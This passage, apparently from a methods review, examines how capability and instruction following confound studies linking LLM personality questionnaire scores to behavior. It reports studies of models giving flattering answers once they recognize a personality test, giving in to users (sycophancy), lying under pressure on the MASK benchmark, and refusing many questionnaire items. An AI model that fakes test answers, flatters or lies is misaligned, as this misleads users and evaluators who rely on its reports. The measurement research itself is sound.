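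Serapio-García and colleagues computed alpha separately for each of 18 models, mostly from the PaLM, Llama 2 and Mistral families, which are now several generations old. They gave each model the questionnaires 1,250 times, varying the instructions, the wording of the answer scale and a short biography for the model to adopt ("My favorite food is mushroom ravioli"). For the base model PaLM 62B, alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67 across the Big Five. For instruction-tuned models of the same size, it averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. Alpha also rose with size among instruction-tuned models, but not among base models.

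A second check was whether two different Big Five questionnaires gave matching scores for the same trait. These are the average correlations between them:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.01 | 0.59 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| PaLM 62B | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.80 |

The effect of size depends on instruction tuning. Among the base models, the one with 70 billion parameters did no better than the one with 7 billion. Serapio-García and colleagues found that the improvements tracked the models' performance on reading comprehension, question answering and reasoning, and they suspect that the same mechanisms drive both. That is plausible, but their prompts also told each model to answer in line with a biography, so a high alpha partly reflects how consistently the model followed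 that instruction.

A high alpha can also come from response bias. If some models agree more readily than others, their answers to items keyed in the same direction will correlate even without a shared trait. Meyer and colleagues computed alpha across models for 29 scales and tasks, and found values of 0.85 to 0.96 where nearly all the items were keyed in the same direction. The average correlation between items fell almost linearly as the share of reverse-keyed items grew (r = −0.95, compared with −0.41 in people). The main questionnaire used by Serapio-García and colleagues has many reverse-keyed items, so agreeing with everything cannot explain its high alpha values.

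Small models can also be consistent on one scale and not on another. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), which gave models a wide range of personas, Llama 3.2 3B had an alpha of 0.95 for extraversion, the same as GPT-3.5. Its alpha was 0.02 on the questionnaire's lie scale, which asks about small faults that nearly everyone has, compared with 0.79 for GPT-4 and 0.86 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *MindShift* (2025) gave models the MMPI, a long clinical questionnaire. Most had alphas of around 0.8, but models that answered paired statements inconsistently had lower ones.

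Large models can even give more coherent answers than people. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) showed models a student's answers to one questionnaire and had them predict that student's answers to six others. They did this for 272 students and compared the correlations between scales in the predicted and real answers. If the predicted correlations were as strong as the real ones, the slope relating them would be 1. It was 0.52 for the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters and 1.53 for the one with 14 billion. The larger models still somewhat exaggerated the correlations after the researchers corrected for measurement error in the students' answers.

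The larger models had evidently learned which traits go together in people, but they applied the pattern too strictly. A model that has learned this pattern could also give consistent answers about itself, so high consistency is weak evidence of a disposition. The smaller models may encode more of the pattern than their answers show. When Hsu and colleagues predicted the students' answers from the models' internal activations, the slopes differed much less between models (1.38 to 1.77), although a test with synthetic data showed that this method inflates slopes.

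### How inconsistent small models distort a correlation

Random error in a questionnaire's scores weakens their correlation with any other measure. A questionnaire's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that is not error, and the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of that reliability. With a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.30 shrinks to about 0.21. Researchers can reduce this error by giving the questionnaire many times and averaging the scores.

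Averaging does not correct small models' errors if those errors are systematic. On a balanced scale, where half the statements are reverse-scored, a model that gives every statement the same answer scores at the midpoint, and a model that answers at random scores there on average. If more capable models describe themselves as agreeable, capability will correlate with agreeableness scores even if the small models have no trait level that the questionnaire could detect.

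Suppose that half the models in a sample are small and average 3.0 on agreeableness, the other half are large and average 4.0, and the standard deviation within each half is 0.5. The difference between the halves and the spread within them each contribute 0.25 to the total variance. Size therefore accounts for half the variance, so its correlation with agreeableness is √0.5, or about 0.71, which is close to the 0.7 assumed in the earlier example of agreeableness and sycophancy.

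Tosato, Helbling and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, which tested open models with 1 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. Larger models' self-ratings were higher on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and lower on neuroticism, narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others). Both trends were significant, and the largest models' averages were outside the usual human range.

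The trend could arise because small models misinterpret the statements, because large ones give flattering answers, or because large ones really do behave better. Comparing answers to forward and reverse statements helps identify the first cause, since a model that misinterprets them gives similar answers to both. Excluding such models removes much of the problem, but it also narrows the range of capability in the sample.

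### Recognizing the test and choosing the desirable answer

Socially desirable responding means answering to look good instead of describing oneself accurately. Balanced wording does not remove it. A model that gives socially desirable answers will reject "I worry about things" and accept "I keep my cool", just as a calm model would, so the method of Meyer and colleagues attributes these answers to the trait rather than to bias.

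Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, tested for social desirability bias by varying how many of 100 Big Five statements a prompt contained. Twenty statements together are easier to recognize as a personality test than one alone. When the number rose from 1 to 20, GPT-4's average conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Across the five traits, its answers moved in the desirable direction by an average of 1.20 standard deviations of human scores.

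GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified five statements as coming from a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. When the prompt contained only one statement, telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey shifted its answers about as much as showing it five statements. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed only what the model was told about the situation. When they reversed the wording of every statement, the shift fell from 1.22 to 0.54 standard deviations but did not disappear, so a tendency to agree cannot fully explain it.

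If more capable models did this more, capability would play the same role as the ability to identify criteria does in job applicants. But the evidence that capability drives the shift is less firm. When prompts contained ten statements instead of one, answers shifted by 1.06 standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.48 for GPT-3.5 and 0.18 for Llama 2. Salecha and colleagues describe larger and more recent models as more biased. However, the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models they tested both had 70 billion parameters, so the fivefold difference between them must come from something other than size, such as training data or post-training. Recognizing the test did not ensure a large shift either, since the two Claude 3 models shifted by only 0.29 and 0.62.

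These models are also old, and the method may not work well on current ones. It compares a model's answers when it sees one statement with its answers when it sees several. A model that recognizes a personality test from a single statement would give desirable answers from the start and show no shift.

### Forced choice between equally desirable statements

One remedy is to make models choose between two statements that sound equally good. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the desirability of 98 Big Five statements on a 9-point scale. They then formed 30 pairs, each containing statements about two different traits with ratings at most 0.18 points apart. For each pair, a model indicates on a 7-point scale which statement describes it better.

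The researchers used a form of item response theory in which each answer depends on the difference between how well the two statements fit the respondent, which let them compare trait levels between respondents. Adding up the choices would not produce usable scores, because every point for one trait comes at the expense of another and all models would have the same total.

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each played 50 invented people with known trait levels, answering once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the instruction to make a good impression shifted scores significantly in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait. With forced choice, it did so for only 4. Forced-choice scores matched the invented people's trait levels less closely, though most correlations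 stayed above 0.50. Part of this difference may be because the rating scale collected 60 answers and forced choice only 30.

The study shows that models can fake answers on a rating scale when told to, but not that they do so unprompted. It also gives little evidence that this tendency grows with capability. Even the smallest models, such as GPT-5 nano, shifted on every trait with ordinary ratings, and the shift that remained with forced choice was not consistently related to size tier. Forced choice is still useful for comparing models because it reduces the effect of a model's ability to spot the better-sounding answer. Researchers who use both formats can check whether a correlation between questionnaire answers and behavior appears in both.

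### Whether scale brings stability

Tosato and colleagues found that larger models also gave more stable answers. They gave each model the questions in 250 random orders, one at a time within a single conversation, and measured how much its answer to each question varied. They always took the most probable answer, so the variation came from the preceding questions. This variation fell significantly with model size, but even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the 5-point scale. The researchers add that part of the improvement may be a ceiling effect, because answers near the end of a scale have less room to vary. Han and colleagues found that instruction tuning also made scores more stable for five of the six traits they measured.

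Tosato and colleagues call this persistent instability and consider it a safety problem, but it matters less for correlations between models. If the deviations of nine questions are independent, a standard deviation of 0.3 per question becomes 0.1 for a trait score from a single run, and averaging over 250 runs makes it negligible. The instability is a concern mainly for studies that give a questionnaire once, especially for the small models they test.

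The way researchers give a questionnaire can create differences between small and large models. Keeping earlier questions in the conversation made answers less consistent in the 19 models below 50 billion parameters and more consistent in the four larger ones. Letting a model reason before answering usually raises its benchmark scores, but it made questionnaire answers more variable in most of the models tested.

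### One component across 45 questionnaires

If capability affected questionnaire answers in general, models' scores on different questionnaires should share a common component. Plisiecki and colleagues found a large one. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, emotion, values, thinking styles, mental health and well-being, with one statement per prompt. They computed one score per model for each questionnaire, weighting the statements by a factor or component analysis of the models' answers. In a principal component analysis of these scores, the first component explained 47.1% of the variance, the second 12.0% and the third 6.8%. The first component correlated above 0.5 in magnitude with 32 of the 45 questionnaires, including ones on subjects as different as empathy, mindfulness and the need for certainty.

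The researchers call this component the Pinocchio dimension because it seems to reflect how readily a model claims an inner life. Models with high scores agreed more with statements such as "When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming". To test this reading, the researchers asked the models to answer as a typical human, which removes the need to claim any experience of their own. The variance in answers between models fell by about 61%. The researchers then scored each model on its original answers, giving more weight to the statements on which variance had fallen most. This score correlated 0.86 with the component, partly because both are calculated from the same answers.

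Three psychology students, who did not know the hypothesis, also rated statements for properties such as how much they concern inner life and how socially desirable they are, meaning how favorably agreement would portray a person. In a regression on 289 statements that included all six properties, statements more concerned with inner life had higher correlations with the component (a standardized coefficient of 0.23), and more socially desirable statements had lower ones (−0.41). A model at the low end thus tends to deny feelings and give answers that look good. Together, the six properties explained 22.1% of the variation in these correlations.

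Scoring conventions may have obscured this result. Seven of the ten statements with the strongest negative correlations come from one questionnaire, the BIS/BAS scales, whose standard form uses 1 for "very true for me" and 4 for "very false for me". If the researchers kept that order, a negative correlation on these statements means that high-scoring models agreed with them. The component could also include a general tendency to agree, because the weights came from the models' answers rather than from the published scoring keys.

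Models from the same developer can score very differently on the component. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro −10.34, the lowest of all 50 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52 and Gemini 2.5 Pro −7.54. The authors suspect that post-training produces the component by making models agreeable and discouraging them from presenting themselves as human. They doubt that developers aim for it, because each developer's models differ so much.

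The shared component has not been shown to be capability. In both pairs, the more powerful version scored far lower, and the highest score (8.05) belonged to Command R7B, a small model, but these are only five of the 50 models. Plisiecki and colleagues do not relate the component to model size, benchmark scores or any other measure of capability. Its dominance is not evidence either, since any widely shared habit of answering would produce a dominant component.

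Testing the idea would be easy, because the researchers have published every model's score and many of the models have public benchmark results. With 50 models, a correlation of about 0.28 between the two would be statistically significant. If the correlation were weak, adjusting for capability would leave most of the component in the questionnaire scores, where it could still correlate with behavior.

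## How capability affects behavior scores, and scoring methods that remove it

Capability also affects many behavior scores, because most of the tasks in trait studies take some skill. Several newer scoring methods partly separate what a model can do from what it tends to do.

### What the tasks require besides a trait

Han and colleagues' gambling game is the Columbia Card Task, which psychologists use to measure risk-taking. In its standard form, the player knows how many of the 32 cards are loss cards, how many points each gain card adds and how many a loss card subtracts. Turning over a loss card ends the round. Players who turn over more cards count as more risk-seeking.

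Take a round in which gain cards earn 30 points and a loss card costs 250. If there are L loss cards and the player has already turned over k gain cards, one more card raises the expected total only if:

(32 − k − L) × 30 > L × 250

With one loss card, this holds up to k = 22, so a player who wants the most points on average turns over 23 cards. With three loss cards, the same player stops after four, because a fifth would only break even on average, but the player's attitude to risk hasn't changed. A model that ignores the numbers and turns over ten cards every time looks timid in the first round and reckless in the second.

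Averaged over the two rounds, the player who maximizes points turns over 13.5 cards and the model turns over 10, so the model appears risk-averse. If most rounds had three loss cards, the same habit would make it appear risk-seeking. Weak arithmetic can therefore raise or lower the score, depending on which rounds the researchers choose. They can detect the problem by checking whether a model turns over far fewer cards when there are more loss cards.

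Trait studies have also scored honesty as calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives 70% confidence. Calibration scores can depend on knowledge as well as self-assessment. Suppose every model in a study gives 95% confidence for every answer. A model that is right 90% of the time is off by 5 percentage points, and one that is right 60% of the time is off by 35. The more knowledgeable model gets a better honesty score, although neither model assessed itself.

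A sycophancy score based on changed answers depends on how confident the model was in its original answer. Suppose a user's objection lowers the log-odds of that answer by 1.5. (Log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model gives that answer.) A model that was 60% likely to give its answer falls from 0.41 to −1.09, or 25%. A model that was 95% likely falls from 2.94 to 1.44, or 81%. The objection lowers the log-odds equally for both models, but only the first will usually change its answer. On factual questions, more capable models will tend to be more confident, with good reason. Knowledge matters less for moral dilemmas with no agreed answer, such as those Han and colleagues used, but a model that reasons before answering may still give the same answer more consistently.

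In the extreme case, a model answers at random. If the user always takes the side opposite the model's first answer, the model's second answer will agree with the user half the time even if the objection has no effect, giving the model a sycophancy score of 50%. Researchers can correct for this by also repeating the question without an objection and measuring how often the model changes its answer.

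### Capability in safety benchmarks

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely safety benchmark scores track capability across 27 base models and 26 chat models. Some of those benchmarks test the same behaviors as trait studies. The figures are dated, since Llama 3 70B was among the strongest chat models included, but the method is easy to repeat.

They first collected scores on 12 capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. Each model's capability score was its value on the first principal component of these scores, which accounted for 70.8% of the variance among the chat models. The listed capability scores range from −7.56 for a Qwen 1.5 model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

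The researchers then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark. They reversed some benchmarks so that a higher score always meant safer behavior. As a check, they did the same with training compute, which they could find or estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models. These are some of the results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability score | Correlation with training compute |
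|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Language models rate the replies highly | 0.787 | 0.798 |
| Chatbot Arena | People prefer the replies to another model's | 0.621 | 0.615 |
| ETHICS | The model recognizes everyday moral norms | 0.822 | 0.816 |
| TruthfulQA | The model avoids common misconceptions | 0.812 | 0.831 |
| MACHIAVELLI | The model does little harm in text adventure games | −0.499 | −0.316 |
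| Sycophancy | The model does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.668 | −0.668 |

For comparison, pairs of capability benchmarks correlated 0.675 on average. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA are hard to distinguish from ordinary capability tests. Ren and colleagues suggest that ETHICS differs from MACHIAVELLI because it tests moral knowledge rather than a propensity, but they say researchers should always measure the correlation instead of trusting such distinctions. Their results for BBQ, a test of social bias, support this advice. The correlation with capability was 0.768 on questions whose text settles the answer, and −0.373 on questions whose text leaves it open and only a stereotype would favor one person.

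The paper's title refers to presenting capability gains as safety gains. This is not possible when the correlation is negative, so the paper at one point groups MACHIAVELLI and sycophancy with the low-correlation benchmarks, even though it counts only values below 0.40 as low. For a questionnaire study, correlations of −0.668 and +0.668 are equally problematic, because the sign affects only the direction of the confounding.

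In the sycophancy result, more capable models gave in more, the opposite of the invented example near the start. If capability also correlated 0.7 with self-reported agreeableness, as in that example, it would create a correlation of about 0.7 × 0.668 = +0.47 between agreeableness and sycophancy. Psychologists would expect a positive correlation, so this would look like confirmation that the questionnaire works.

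Capability may correlate positively with sycophancy on one test and negatively on another, so a correlation from one test is a poor guide to what another will show. On some tests, a model may have to infer what the user prefers before it can repeat the user's preferred answer, and weak models do this less well. In the dilemmas of Han and colleagues, the user states a preference outright, so the model's initial certainty probably matters more.

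The Chatbot Arena result matters for studies that use human ratings as behavior scores. Contreras asked people to rate traits such as responsiveness rather than pick the better reply, but a generally impressive reply could still raise those ratings.

The calibration results show how much a formula can matter. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between a model's probabilities and what turned out to be true. If each answer is simply right or wrong, it splits into two parts:

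Brier score = average of (p − confidence)² + average of p × (1 − p)

Here p is the model's accuracy at a given level of confidence. The first part is calibration error. The second, called refinement, is smallest when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence has no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.09. One that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is equally well calibrated but has a worse Brier score of 0.24.

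Ren and colleagues measured chat models' accuracy and calibration on the knowledge benchmark MMLU. The correlation between the two was 0.955 when they measured calibration with the Brier score, but only 0.201 when they used the square root of the Brier score's first part. They took confidence from the probabilities models assign to answers. Studies that ask models to state their confidence should not assume the second measure is equally safe, because of the problem with models that always answer 95%.

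A low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good, as the paper acknowledges. A test that produced random numbers would have a correlation near zero. A high correlation does not prove that a benchmark is bad either, because developers might train their most capable models harder to behave well. The benchmark could then be measuring a real propensity that accompanies capability.

### Comparing a model's statements with its own beliefs

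A false statement can be a lie or a mistake, and a test that scores only correctness does not separate the two. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, compares each model's statements with its own beliefs instead of with the facts. It defines a belief as the answer a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt encourages it to lie.

The benchmark has 1,500 examples, each built around a claim with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to misstate the fact. To determine the model's belief, the researchers separately ask about the claim three times in neutral terms and, for yes-or-no claims, add two indirect questions. Another language model extracts the answer from each reply, and a program compares the answers. A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if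 it contradicts the belief. The honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, and accuracy is how often the belief matches the facts.

A model is inaccurate but honest if it wrongly believes the poverty rate was below 5% and repeats this under pressure. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest (rank correlations with compute of 0.873 for accuracy and −0.599 for honesty).

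The method removes the advantage that knowledge gives on tests like TruthfulQA, but its score is still related to capability. The correlation of −0.599 with compute is large enough to confound a questionnaire study. Part of this correlation comes from the scoring, which does not count evasive replies or cases without a consistent belief as lies. Small models answer the neutral questions less consistently, so fewer of their replies can count as lies.

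This can change which of two models ranks as more honest. Llama 3.2 1B lied in 13.1% of cases and was explicitly honest in 13.9%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% and was explicitly honest in 47.6%. If the honesty score is the share of cases without a lie, Llama appears more honest, with 86.9% against Claude's 73.4%. But in 73% of cases Llama either evaded the question or had no consistent belief. If we count only the cases in which each model either lied or was explicitly honest, Llama was honest in 51% of them and Claude in 64%.

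Ren and colleagues tested a similar correction by excluding cases without a consistent belief. The negative correlation with compute weakened but did not disappear. The exclusion did remove the correlation under a stricter measure, which counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten attempts. Trait studies that use MASK should therefore report results with these cases excluded.

Instruction following can still affect honesty scores, because lying in these examples often means completing a task. Some prompts contain a draft with false claims and ask the model to continue it. A model that can't follow the request well may produce nothing that counts as a lie, and would then look honest.

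The labels are reasonably reliable. When the researchers labeled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones in 86.4% of cases. They also asked GPT-4o afterward, without the pressure to lie, whether its statements had been true, and its answers agreed with the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines dishonesty the same way and publishes benchmark scores for its 18 models, so readers can check how dishonesty relates to capability.

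### A band of suitable trait levels

More ability never lowers the expected score on a capability test, but either too much or too little of a trait can lead to a bad choice. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each question a band of trait levels at which a model is likely to answer well.

In their simplest example, a model prefers red objects to blue ones and has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does, so the second question has a wider band. A model's errors across many such questions show how strong its preference is.

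The probability of a good answer is a product of two S-shaped curves, one for each end of the band:

P = σ(a′ × (θ − l)) × σ(a′ × (u − θ)) / σ(a′ × r)²

Here θ is the model's trait level, l and u are the lower and upper ends of the band, r is half its width, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The steepness a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 is greater for narrower bands. Dividing by σ(a′ × r)² sets the probability in the middle of the band to exactly 1, and the probability at either end is roughly 0.5. If the upper end moves to infinity, the formula becomes the ordinary capability curve, like the one used for the Epoch Capabilities Index.

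One question from their risk test offers a researcher three sources of funding: a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400, or a 75.2% chance of $515. The first is the best choice. The third is worth only $387 on average, and even a win would bring just $15 more than the first. The scale runs from −3 (extremely risk-seeking) to +3 (extremely risk-averse), and the question's band is −1 to +3. That gives r = 2 and, with a = 1, a′ = 1.65. The formula then predicts:

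| Trait level θ | Probability of choosing the guaranteed $500 |
|---|---|
| −2 (strongly risk-seeking) | 17% |
| −1 | 54% |
| 0 (neutral) | 90% |
| +1 (middle of the band) | 100% |
| +3 (extremely risk-averse) | 54% |

The last row makes little sense, since an extremely risk-averse model has no reason to turn down the guaranteed $500. This happens because the scale stops at +3. GPT-4.1, which set the bands, had instructions to use +3 as the upper end whenever even the most risk-averse model would choose well, but the formula treats +3 as a real limit. Researchers could fix this by removing the upper limit for such questions.

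The researchers estimate a model's trait level, θ, by finding the value that makes its pattern of good and bad choices most probable. They wrote about 350 easy questions for each of four traits, so that errors would reflect the trait instead of a lack of skill. Choosing the best answer to the funding question, $500, takes almost no calculation, whereas the Columbia Card Task requires a new calculation every round.

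To test the method, the researchers instructed 12 models to adopt seven levels of each trait, from −3 to +3. The instructed and estimated levels correlated at 0.9 or higher for most combinations of model and trait. The researchers also trained classifiers for nine models to predict from a question's demands whether the model would answer it correctly. Under neutral instructions, adding trait demands to 18 capability demands raised the classifiers' average AUROC from 0.673 to 0.693. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure.) On six existing benchmarks and a different set of 12 models, the gain was 0.019 when the classifier had not been trained on the benchmark, and close to zero when it had.

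Easy questions reduce the role of capability but may not eliminate it for small models. Llama 3.2 3B had an estimated risk level of −2.79 without any instructions, by far the most risk-seeking of the 12 models. Yet when the researchers told it to have an absolute preference for the maximum possible upside, the estimate was −0.27, which is much less risk-seeking. The model may simply have been picking the largest number in the question, such as $515 in the funding question, which would make it appear risk-seeking.

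Trait studies usually measure models' behavior without instructions, and the formula fits that behavior poorly for risk. The pseudo-R² was 0.12 or lower for 11 of the 12 models, where 1 is a perfect fit and values near 0 mean that the estimated trait level explains almost nothing about which questions a model gets right. This may only mean that most models are nearly risk-neutral and make few errors that depend on risk, but then the test has little variation between models for a questionnaire to predict.

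Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out a similar ambiguity in another trait they studied, the readiness to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge. Llama 3.2 stayed on the cautious side even when instructed to be overconfident. The researchers cannot tell whether the model resisted the instructions or was not capable enough to follow them.

### Separating sensitivity from criterion

Many behavior scores are rates, such as how often a model refuses a request or uses a tool. These rates depend on both how well the model recognizes when to act and how readily it acts. Signal detection theory separates the two. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to decisions about whether to act.

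The method needs two rates: how often a model acts when it should (H, for hits) and how often it acts when it should not (F, for false alarms). From these come sensitivity, written d′, and the criterion c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Suppose one model acts in 50% of the cases where it should and 16% of those where it should not, and another acts in 84% and 50%. Both have a sensitivity of about 1, and both are right 67% of the time if the two kinds of case are equally common. But their criteria are about +0.5 and −0.5, so the first is biased against acting and the second toward it. Dong and colleagues found a similar pair on When2Call, a benchmark for deciding when to use a tool. Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same accuracy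 (0.65 and 0.64), but Gemma rarely called the tool and Phi called it in most cases.

A criterion calculated in this way depends on which examples a benchmark contains. To put models on a common scale, the researchers wrote 1,880 questions about whether using a tool would be wise in some situation, and calculated a score E for how much closer the tool would bring things to normal. A humidifier scores +2 in a very dry room and −2 in a dangerously wet one. An industrial dehumidifier scores −3 and +3. The same knowledge is needed in both rooms, but the right answer changes. They then fitted this curve to each model's answers:

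probability of "yes" = σ(s × (E − τ))

The slope s measures sensitivity. The criterion τ is the value of E at which the model is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no", and a positive τ indicates reluctance to act.

Across 44 open models, sensitivity behaved like a capability. In the Qwen3 family, for example, it rose from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion. The criterion did not vary consistently with size across families. Two versions of Mistral Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10.

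The researchers also checked whether sensitivity on their questions predicted sensitivity on four other benchmarks. They compared 18 models with reliable estimates, then adjusted for the logarithm of parameter count and, for the 15 models with MMLU scores, for MMLU:

| Benchmark | Raw, 18 models | Adjusted for size | Raw, 15 models | Adjusted for MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (calling a function only if it fits) | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
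| QuestBench (recognizing missing information) | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| When2Call (choosing when to call a tool) | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| When2Tool (judging whether a task needs a tool) | 0.02 | −0.18 | −0.27 | −0.67 |

Adjusting for size barely changed the first three correlations, whereas adjusting for MMLU lowered them by about 0.2, as expected if parameter count is a poor measure of capability. The correlations that remain are borderline significant, with p-values between 0.04 and 0.06. They may reflect a specific skill at judging when to act, or general capability that the 570 MMLU questions did not capture. The When2Tool correlation of −0.67 is stronger than any of them and has the wrong sign, so sensitivity does not carry over to every such task.

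For a trait study, the criterion is the more useful score, but capability can affect τ. In the researchers' data, τ is almost exactly −0.09 + 3.22 × c / d′. Two models that are equally reluctant to act, with c = 0.5, would have τ values of 2.59 and 0.98 if their sensitivities (d′) were 0.6 and 1.5. The weaker model would appear far more cautious only because the formula divides by its low sensitivity. Researchers comparing models' tendencies on one benchmark can avoid this by using c.

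Some models also tend to answer "no" whatever the question. Dong and colleagues tested for this by reversing the wording, for example by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant acting. A bias toward "no" makes a model look more reluctant to act under the normal wording and less reluctant under the reversed wording, much as response bias affects forward-worded and reverse-worded questionnaire statements. Qwen3.5 27B's criterion was +3.07 with the normal wording and averaged −3.41 with the reversed ones. The average of the two is −0.17, so the model was close to neutral about acting but strongly biased toward "no". Three other models out of the 16 tested showed the same pattern. If a trait questionnaire also used "yes" or "no" answers, this bias could affect both the trait and behavior scores and make them correlate.

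The best evidence that criterion and sensitivity are separable comes from changing the criterion directly. Researchers made a model more likely to act by adding a vector to its internal activations, then trained a copy of the original model to imitate the altered one. The criterion (τ) moved toward acting in all four models they tested. In Qwen3 8B, it went from +2.33 to −2.11. Sensitivity did not change significantly in any of the four, although the data could not rule out a modest change in two of them.

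The trained models also became readier to act on six other benchmarks. Across different models, however, the criterion on the study's questions was almost uncorrelated with the criterion on When2Call (r = −0.01) or QuestBench (−0.02). The correlation with BFCL was 0.51, but it fell to 0.21 without the three models that had the lowest τ. Readiness to act can therefore shift across many tasks within one model, even though differences between models on one task do not predict differences on another. A questionnaire meant to predict a general tendency to act would have the same problem, because a model that is cautious in one task may not be cautious in another.

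## How instruction following links questionnaire answers to behavior

A model has to follow instructions both to answer a questionnaire in the required format and to complete the behavioral task. If the prompt also assigns it a character, it has to play that character in both. Instruction following can therefore connect the two scores in ways that general capability does not, although the two abilities are hard to separate.

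### How far instruction following differs from general capability

The best-known test of instruction following is IFEval, which gives models instructions that a program can check, such as using certain keywords or keeping to a length limit. IFEval scores were only moderately related to general capability on an older public leaderboard of open models. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, fitted a general factor to the leaderboard's six benchmarks. IFEval loaded on this factor at 0.59, compared with 0.95 for the knowledge test MMLU-Pro and at least 0.97 for BIG-Bench Hard, so the factor left about 65% of the variance in IFEval scores unexplained. Among models with equal general capability, those that did better on IFEval tended to do slightly worse on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark.

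The relation is closer in more recent data. In the analysis by Haznitrama and colleagues, IFBench had a loading of 0.86, slightly higher than MMLU-Pro's 0.83. The two analyses used different tests and different models, so they don't show that the relation has grown stronger over time. The older leaderboard also included base models, which can score well on knowledge tests and still fail to keep to a length limit, and this may have lowered IFEval's loading.

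Much of the overlap comes from comparing very weak models with very strong ones. *IFMTBench* (2026), which tests whether models follow instructions while translating, ranked 15 models much as IFEval did (a rank correlation of 0.92). Among the top eight, the correlation fell to 0.65 and was not statistically significant. A narrower range usually lowers a correlation, and eight models is a small sample, but the result suggests that strong models also differ in which kinds of instructions they follow well.

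Training can also improve general capability without improving instruction following. *Instruction-Tuned, but Not More Verifiable Instruction-Following* (2026) tested adapters, small sets of added weights, that developers had trained on instruction data. Across three base models, the adapters greatly improved numerical reasoning but not scores on the instruction-following benchmarks IFEval and IFBench. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), training on a selected, high-quality part of a dataset raised scores on knowledge benchmarks but not on IFEval. Adjusting only for general capability can therefore leave some confounding by instruction following.

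### Missing answers

Researchers usually drop a model that ignores the answer format on either the questionnaire or the task, because it produces no usable score. Only models that comply with both formats remain in the sample. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), for example, compared seven models under assigned personas after excluding Gemma 3 4B, which too often failed to answer.

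Excluding refusals can remove much of the data. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) gave eight models a standard Big Five questionnaire. On average, the models refused 54% of the questions when they could reply freely and 31% when they had to pick an option. Refusal depended heavily on post-training. Of two models built on Mistral 7B, one refused every question and the other almost none. In a typical refusal, the model said that an AI has no personal preferences or emotions, which its developers may have trained it to say.

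Excluding noncompliant models can reduce confounding. Suppose that instruction following correlates 0.6 with both self-reported agreeableness and a behavior score, and that nothing else connects the two scores. They then correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If the exclusions halve the standard deviation of instruction following among the remaining models, the covariance of the two scores falls from 0.36 to 0.09, and the variance of each score falls from 1 to 0.73. The correlation drops to 0.09 / 0.73, or about 0.12. However, this result applies only to compliant models.

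Missing replies within a model are more troublesome, because they can change its score. For example, a model might give in to 40 of 100 users and stand firm against the other 60. If half of its firm replies contain explanations so long that the program can't classify them, 40 of the 70 usable replies give in, and its sycophancy score is 57%. A model with the same tendency and better formatting would score 40%. Researchers should report how many replies they discarded for each model, and have people read a sample of them.

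### What assigned personas reveal

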